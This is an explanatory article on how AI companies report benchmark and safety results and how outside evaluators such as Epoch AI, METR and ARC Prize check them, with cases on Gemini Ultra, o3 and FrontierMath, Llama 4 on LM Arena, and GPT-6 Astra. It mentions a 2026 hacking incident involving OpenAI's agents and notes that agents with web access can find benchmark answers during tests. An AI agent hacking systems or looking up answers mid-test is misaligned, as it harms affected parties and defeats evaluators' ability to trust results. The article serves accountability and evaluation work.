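# AI companies' announcements, independent checks of their claims, and public trust

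## What AI companies announce and who checks it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general AI models. When one of them releases a model, it usually writes and publishes both a launch post, which gives a few headline results, and a system card, which reports the company's capability and safety tests. Much of what the public learns about the model on its first day comes from these two documents. Customers use the scores to choose products, and journalists use them to decide which company is ahead. Outside evaluators, which test models or review the developer's evidence, mostly publish later.

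### Five kinds of claim

The most common claim AI companies make is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A score is self-reported if the company that built the model also ran the test. To confirm a self-reported score, someone else has to run the same model on the same tasks under the same conditions and get the same score, within random variation.

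"The same conditions" include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and how the tester collects its answers. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changing only the harness shifts scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the range expected from chance on so few questions. Developers' published scores on that benchmark match independent runs.

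Rerunning a benchmark can check a company's score, but not what the score measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, points out that few if any benchmarks have been validated. Validating a test of "reasoning" means showing that it tracks reasoning. Researchers can compare a new benchmark with an older one, but the older one may be invalid too. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence. A company that goes from "our model scored 90%" to "our model reasons like an expert" has made a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

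Companies also announce real-world feats, such as a model proving a theorem or finding a zero-day (a software flaw that the software's maker did not know about). The best evidence for these claims is the proof or the flaw itself. If a proof is written formally, a program such as Lean can check every step, which settles whether the argument is correct. If the claim is about a software flaw, the maker can confirm it and issue a fix. Neither check shows how many attempts failed or how much people helped, which is information usually kept in the company's own logs.

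Testing a claim about productivity requires a comparison with the same work done without AI, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns tasks to the two conditions. User testimony is a poor substitute. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, ran such a trial with experienced open-source programmers. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the trial found that they systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them.

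Findings about safety are harder to settle, because many of them are claims that something does not happen. If a test finds no problem, the model may be safe or the test may be weak. In his July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan uses an OpenAI study to show that the choice of statistics can matter as much as the experiment. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological weapon and split the task into five steps, from conceiving the threat to releasing the agent. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five steps, and students at three. OpenAI treated the steps as five separate hypotheses, applied the usual correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence for each, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the steps are parts of a single task, so OpenAI should have added the results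 together, and that the total was significant. The correction is a reasonable guard against chance findings, but people wanted to know whether the model helps with the whole task, and Chan's approach answers that question better.

Outsiders who want to check a safety finding therefore need the underlying evidence as well as the conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with employee-like access try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would gain from this arrangement, but evaluators probably couldn't do the work with less access.

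The last kind of claim is about a model's significance, such as an announcement that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) has arrived. No experiment can settle such a claim until the speaker says what would count. Two people can agree on every score a model has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. A definition with a test attached, fixed before the result is in, would help. Companies often make softer versions of the same claim. In its 2024 launch post for Claude 3 Opus, which Chan quotes, Anthropic credited the model with "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". Anyone with access to the model could check the scores in that post, but nobody could check that phrase.

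### Gemini Ultra, December 2023

A single sentence in a launch post can mix these kinds. On 6 December 2023, for example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, presented the company's new family of models in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). They wrote that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it.

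The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts depends on both the model's score and an estimate of expert performance. The benchmark's creators estimated the expert level at 89.8%, and Gemini Ultra's unrounded score was 90.04%, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point.

The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, had a different problem because the two scores were measured differently. A version of Google's product page from some months later listed 90.0% for Gemini next to 86.4% for GPT-4. OpenAI had measured its score "5-shot", meaning that the prompt contained five solved examples and the model then answered. For Gemini Ultra, Google used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and repeated this 32 times for every question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google counted the agreed answer. Otherwise,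 Google discarded all 32 and used the answer that the model gave directly, with no written reasoning. Google chose the threshold for agreement using a separate set of validation questions.

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives both models' scores under both procedures. Its appendix adds an intermediate procedure that uses 32 reasoned answers but no switching rule.

| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
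|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt (5-shot) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, no switching rule | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers with the switching rule | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row and 2.3 in the second, but Gemini Ultra leads by 2.75 in the third. So the ranking depended on the switching rule, which raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points and left GPT-4's unchanged.

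In Google's defence, it ran GPT-4 through the same elaborate procedure and its own model still scored higher, and it published the row in which its model lost. Using a technique that gets more out of a model is not improper. But Google introduced the procedure itself, as a "new benchmark approach", and an ordinary chatbot user does not get 32 drafts per question. On his Substack, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out from Google's own table that the lead depended on the procedure, and wondered when Google would build the technique into the product. The 90.04% score is a valid measurement, but the claim "better than GPT-4 on MMLU" holds only with that procedure.

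The technical report gave the full testing procedure, but the launch post gave only part of it. The post's text explained only that a new approach let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions". A chart labelled Gemini Ultra's 90.0% "CoT@32" and GPT-4's 86.4% "5-shot", which showed specialists that the methods differed but meant little to most other readers. The later product page had a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques", but it did not include scores obtained with the same technique.

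Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* then repeated the 90.0% figure and the claim about human experts, attributing the claim to Google. Freethink's headline, *Google’s new Gemini AI beats GPT-4 in 30 of 32 tests*, omitted the attribution and changed the claim. Pichai and Hassabis had written that Gemini Ultra exceeded the best existing results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Some of those were speech tests, where Google compared Gemini with other systems because GPT-4 did not support speech.

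A full outside check was impossible that week. Google was still running safety tests on Gemini Ultra and planned a broad release for early the next year, so critics had Google's table but could not rerun the test themselves. Google did not correct the headline in its launch post, and the post's only dated amendment, from 13 December, concerns messaging apps. At least one later account of the criticism also got Google's method wrong. Show notes on Podverse for an interview about the testing company Artificial Analysis cite the Gemini case as a reason to run tests independently, but they describe the method as "32-shot prompts". That term would mean the prompt contained 32 examples, when 32 was the number of answers.

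Newer models overtook both scores long ago, but companies continued to publish comparisons that were not like for like. Chan found one in OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o, which listed the model's MMLU score with chain-of-thought prompting (88.7%) beside rivals' scores without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but not that the rivals' method was different. When Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, it used the original GPT-4's scores from March 2023. OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both were tested.

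Chan doesn't attribute this to fraud, which he thinks is rare. Anthropic used the numbers OpenAI had published, added a footnote about higher ones, and in his experience had built the slightly better model anyway. He thinks that headline claims often mislead, that specific claims about benchmark results are "almost always correct", and that gaps of less than one percentage point mean very little. He answers the question in his title, whether one can trust an AI press release, with "Of course not". That is harsher than his evidence, which suggests that a careful reader of the fine print would have been fairly well informed.

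### Why outsiders start behind

Companies do not always publish the fine print, and they often do not release the model either. Most leading models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on its own servers, and outsiders send questions through an interface that the company controls. The company can update the system behind the interface with little notice, or withdraw a model entirely. Chan's example is code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 generation that was important in comparisons with Google's PaLM. Outside researchers can no longer run it, so they cannot repeat those comparisons.

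When a developer doesn't disclose its test conditions, a tester who gets a lower score cannot easily tell whether the developer made the model look better than it is or the tester ran it badly. Sometimes the tester is at fault. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the generic one that many evaluators use. Epoch AI, an independent tester, finds that faults at the companies that host models are the largest source of evaluation errors. These faults are worst for new models, which are the ones people want tested quickly. A difference between two scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself prove that anyone did something wrong.

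AI companies also know more than their customers about which results they left out. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan suspects that GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on some of the other four, and he may be right, but only OpenAI was in a position to know. Artificial Analysis worries that a company might serve evaluators a different model from the one customers get. To guard against this, it registers accounts that don't use its own domain and runs its tests incognito, according to the notes on Podverse.

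The gap is widest for safety findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint (the saved version of a model that the company is about to release), shortly before launch. Such tests can't reveal what earlier versions did inside the company. Apollo's example is the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident arose much earlier in development.

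### Who does the checking

No single body has the job of checking these claims. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of the present system grew out of efforts to market new models, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies. Seven evaluators appear repeatedly in the cases that follow, funded by donors, customers, investors, the state or a mixture of these.

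Epoch AI runs benchmarks on new models, collects other people's results and built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the grantmaker Coefficient Giving as by far its largest donor, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. According to the same page, Epoch AI has done paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

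METR measures what AI agents can do unaided, such as how long a software task they can complete. More recently, it has also begun to measure whether agents might take actions no human intended. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts substantial free use of their models.

The ARC Prize Foundation, also a nonprofit that relies on donations, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. These are puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge but that have tended to be hard for AI models. The same OpenAI model later received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test, which led to a dispute over which one counted.

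Three of the seven are businesses. Artificial Analysis measures models and agents, the cloud services that run them, and the chips they run on. It sells companies subscriptions to its data. AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* names the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as early backers of Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, a venture-backed startup, focuses on professional work such as law, finance and tax, and keeps many of its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

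LM Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its site see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and Arena ranks the models by these votes. It has since added tests of factual accuracy and of agents. The ranking is free to read. Arena makes its money from paid evaluations for AI companies and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks also pay it. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a company announcement of January 2026, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June the paid evaluations were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

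The UK AI Security Institute is the only government body among the seven. It is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and taxpayers fund it. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to break the safeguards that companies put around them. It often does this before release, for which it needs the companies' agreement.

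## Developers' benchmark scores compared with outside scores

Outside tests that match a company's score rarely make the news, so the well-known disputes are a poor guide to how often company scores are wrong. Epoch AI has made a more systematic comparison. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested itself and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond (the 198 science questions) with the score from its own runs. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

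| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
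| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

To decide whether the difference between a developer's score and its own was more than chance, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch AI's score. By convention, the result must be at least about 2 for a difference to count as more than chance. The largest result was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

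The comparison with Epoch AI's scores is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it would have missed small ones. With a standard error of 2 to 3 points, only a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points counts as significant. This threshold is more lenient than it looks, because much of the standard error comes from luck in which questions ended up in the benchmark, and that luck largely cancels out when both sides use the same 198 questions. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points. Companies may be choosing slightly favourable prompts or runs, or this may be chance. A one-point difference is too small to matter to a customer comparing products.

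A bigger limitation is that GPQA Diamond is among the easiest benchmarks to check. Outsiders run it often and would soon notice an inflated score. Matching scores are harder to get on tests of agents, where the harness can change the result. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 for this reason. Developers also sometimes run only part of a test. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anything from 67% to 71%.

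### Most scores have no second source

Comparisons like Epoch AI's are possible for only a small share of published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party may be an outsider, such as a leaderboard, so the figure doesn't mean that 98% of company claims lack an outside check. Developer-only scores are most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

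Scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5% in 7.2% of all the pairs with several reporters, but in 94 (52%) of the 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same metric. The paper lists the second figure among its headline findings. That figure is less alarming than it looks beside Epoch AI's result, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and honest testers using different settings can easily get scores 5 points apart.

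Readers usually can't find out which settings the testers used. Reuel and colleagues looked for the minimum someone would need to rerun a test: the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, they also looked for details of the harness and its limits. At least one item was missing from 96.5% of results. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details and the developers' entries contained none. The developers' figure is probably too low, since a developer may have printed a setting in a footnote that the study's software did not pick up.

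The scores in a launch post can also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra. At 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, shortly after the post went up, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on one evaluation. By 5:17 p.m. the score was 78%, and the next day it was 83%. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83% to 80.5%, then returned to 83%. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI always verifies its scores before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That explains the differences from the draft that journalists had received, but not the changes to the published post.

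### Which benchmarks get into a launch post

Companies also choose which scores to publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Even the most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of a US school mathematics contest called AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

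Some of this variety is reasonable, because the sample includes models that make images, audio and video, and specialised models need specialised tests. But developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created. OpenAI alone had created ten of the benchmarks it highlighted.

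Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in AI companies' launch posts are marketing tools as much as scientific ones. The study shows that these posts are hard to compare with each other, but it can't show that companies hid bad results, because outsiders don't know which other tests the companies ran. It also leaves out system cards, where companies put many of their less flattering numbers.

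### Chance and selection

Even a score that wasn't selected for being high depends partly on luck. Suppose a model would answer 90% of all questions like those in GPQA Diamond correctly. The standard error of its score on a sample of n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share of correct answers. With p = 0.9 and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of the true share, or roughly between 86% and 94%.

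The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 3 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less in practice because both models answer the same questions. A two-point lead on this benchmark in a launch post is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging many runs of the test removes the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the 198 questions any more representative.

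Publishing only the best of several results also inflates scores. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the average, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. The highest score will be, on average, almost exactly two standard deviations above the average for all variants. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the published score will be about 4 points too high on average, even though every measurement is genuine.

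Testing ten variants gives most of the benefit of testing 27. The expected gain is 0.85 standard deviations with three variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. If some variants really are better than others, part of the gain is real, and picking the best one is ordinary engineering. A fresh test of the winner separates real improvement from luck, because a better model will do well again, while one that was just lucky probably won't.

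### Contaminated tests

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on much of the public web, which includes many old exam questions. A model that has memorised the answers scores just as well for an outside evaluator as for its developer, so the close match in Epoch AI's comparison can't rule out contamination.

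Contamination is well documented. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions, confirmed it for AIME 2024. That test was still the fifth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites older audits in which GPT-4 could supply hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports contamination across widely used test suites, and adds that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years anyway. Agents can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset, and that testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

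The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, but Wohnig and colleagues point out that a private benchmark gives all the authority to whoever runs it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, testers and customers and found that private tests brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis rather than a finding about real companies. FrontierMath illustrates the practical problem with secrecy, since one AI company had access to the questions and its rivals did not.

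### o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new, unpublished problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved about 2%. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled o3, a model it had not yet released, and announced a score of 25.2%.

On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper that OpenAI had helped to pay for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the full arrangement in January. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was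 still putting together. Epoch AI could test any model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch AI asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

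Critics suspected that OpenAI had used its access to raise the score. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about the agreement when the article appeared. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that "Epoch can't vouch for it" before an independent test on the unseen problems.

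The first outside measurements, in early 2025, were of a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could use the programming language Python. Epoch AI got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or let the model work for longer, and that the two may have used different problems. In a comment there, Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, which most of the coverage had missed. Epoch AI did not know exactly what the higher scores meant, and was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model.

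OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives two reasons why this might differ from OpenAI's December figure. The December model was a prerelease version, and FrontierMath had since changed and had a different number of problems. OpenAI confirmed the first point to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles. Computing power could also matter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version scored 76% on those puzzles with limited computing power and 88% when the testers lifted the limits.

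The two FrontierMath scores come from different models, different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computation, and nobody has published how much each difference contributed to the gap. None of the evidence shows that OpenAI made up the 25.2% or trained on the problems. Most likely, OpenAI measured a real system that cost more to run than any ordinary user would pay, then sold a different system under the same name. People who read "o3 scores 25%" in December and bought o3 in April got a model that performed closer to the lower of the two scores OpenAI had published. The undisclosed funding did separate damage because it left OpenAI unable to prove that it hadn't trained on the problems. Its promise was only verbal, which made it hard to check, and the holdout set that could have settled the question wasn't ready.

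The LessWrong essay also questioned what a FrontierMath score means. Glazer had expected a model that scored 25% to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. But according to the essay, o3-mini did well on FrontierMath and could not solve a single recent Olympiad problem. The essay suggested that the format might be the reason. FrontierMath asks for a number or some other short answer that a computer can check, while the Olympiad asks for a proof, and a model may find the right answer without being able to prove it. Outsiders couldn't check this explanation because they couldn't see the FrontierMath problems.

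### FrontierMath after its correction

Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could spot mistakes in them. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and at one point it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. But on 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share was 42%.

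Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which came out on 12 June. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. All the scores in the o3 dispute come from the old version. Errors of this kind mostly understate what models can do, because a correct answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board in the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. Publicly available models long ago passed whatever level o3 had really reached in December 2024.

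Correcting a benchmark can change how models rank. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that finds questions on which unexpectedly many models fail, then has a language model and a human reviewer examine them. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. One test had marked "5 dollars" wrong because the answer key had "$5". In one example, correction moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top. An outside evaluator who reruns a faulty benchmark will get the same score as the company, with the same errors in it.

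OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI now states this on the benchmark's page. In September 2026, Epoch AI added a different kind of test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. The AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget. There is no answer key that could leak or contain errors, at least until someone publishes a solution. The fixed budget also addresses the question of computing power, which made the o3 scores so hard to compare.

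### Llama 4 and LM Arena

The second well-known dispute was over LM Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. According to the fine print, the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Meta admitted promoting scores for a version other than the one available to developers.

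LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LM Arena then changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. This case was worse than o3's because Meta had tuned the experimental Maverick for the kind of contest it was entering, whereas a reader could at least suppose that OpenAI's prerelease model was an early form of the product. Not all of Meta's scores had this problem. In Epoch AI's comparison, the gap between Meta's GPQA Diamond score for the released Maverick and the outside score could have been due to chance, although it was the largest of the eight gaps.

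Wohnig and colleagues repeat an allegation that Meta trained Llama 4 on reworded test questions. Meta denied training on test sets. Epoch AI's result doesn't settle whether the allegation is true, for the same reason that applies to all contamination.

Later in April, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LM Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies could test many versions and withhold the poor results, while most developers did not know the option existed. If chance gave the ratings of 27 equally good variants a standard deviation of 10 points, the top rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's voting data, while 83 models with downloadable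 weights had together received about 30%. Companies can use such data to train models to please voters. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

LM Arena replied that its policy on pre-release testing had been public for more than a year, that any developer could submit more models, and that it published a rating only for the model a company went on to release. It also objected to how the study simulated picking the best of many variants, arguing that some variants really are better than others and that the purpose of testing is to choose the one people prefer.

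The reply is right about the statistics, because if the winning variant collects plenty of new votes, most of the rating it gained by luck should disappear. It is less convincing about the case that started the argument, since the Maverick version with the high rating was not the one Meta had released. Private testing also teaches a company what voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Voters may like a longer or more flattering answer even if it is no more accurate. By 2026 Dave and colleagues were citing the study as documentation of leaderboard manipulation. The study has strong evidence of unequal access, but its evidence on intent is not enough to support that description.

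### Wrong answers and missing answers

Arguments about whether a score is correct can distract from what launch posts leave out. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded tested for bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Companies usually put results from such tests in the system card, which fewer people read.

Scores on knowledge tests usually give only the share of correct answers. A score of 80% doesn't show whether the model admitted that it didn't know the rest or made something up, which matters to almost every user. A wrong answer scores the same as no answer and a guess is sometimes right, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to discourage guessing. In OpenAI's own 2025 tests on PersonQA, its set of questions about people, o3 gave false information 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, according to *Nobody's Perfect*.

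Artificial Analysis measures this separately with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions a model guessed at, out of those it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. In late October, it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at a high setting.

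These percentages leave out the questions that the model got right, so they don't show how often it is wrong overall. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. One that answers only 40% correctly and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest is wrong on 6%, but it declines to answer more than half the time. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a customer needs to know both the share of correct answers and the rate of wrong guesses to decide.

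## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's benchmarks. ARC Prize had run the test itself. On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. Both scores are correct, but people disputed which one to compare with other models' scores and whether either had anything to do with artificial general intelligence.

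### How the games work and how ARC Prize scores them

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the format in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder ways. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

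ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize doesn't count them towards official scores.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and, for every level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. The model's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is that median and a is the number of actions the model takes. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median therefore gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median, where finishing a level would earn 4%. Reasoning between moves, time and computing power do not affect the score.

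Later levels carry more weight, so the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes the first four levels in the same number of actions as humans but never finishes the fifth scores 67%, while one that finishes all five in twice as many actions as humans scores 25%. Using fewer actions than humans on one level earns some extra credit, which can make up for a slower level, but no game can score more than 100%. The final score is the average over all the games.

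A typical person would not score 100%. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the ten testers could finish it, and people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the scoring rule makes a figure well below 100% likely.

### OpenAI's objection in July 2026

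When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. Five days later, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was lowering Sol's score.

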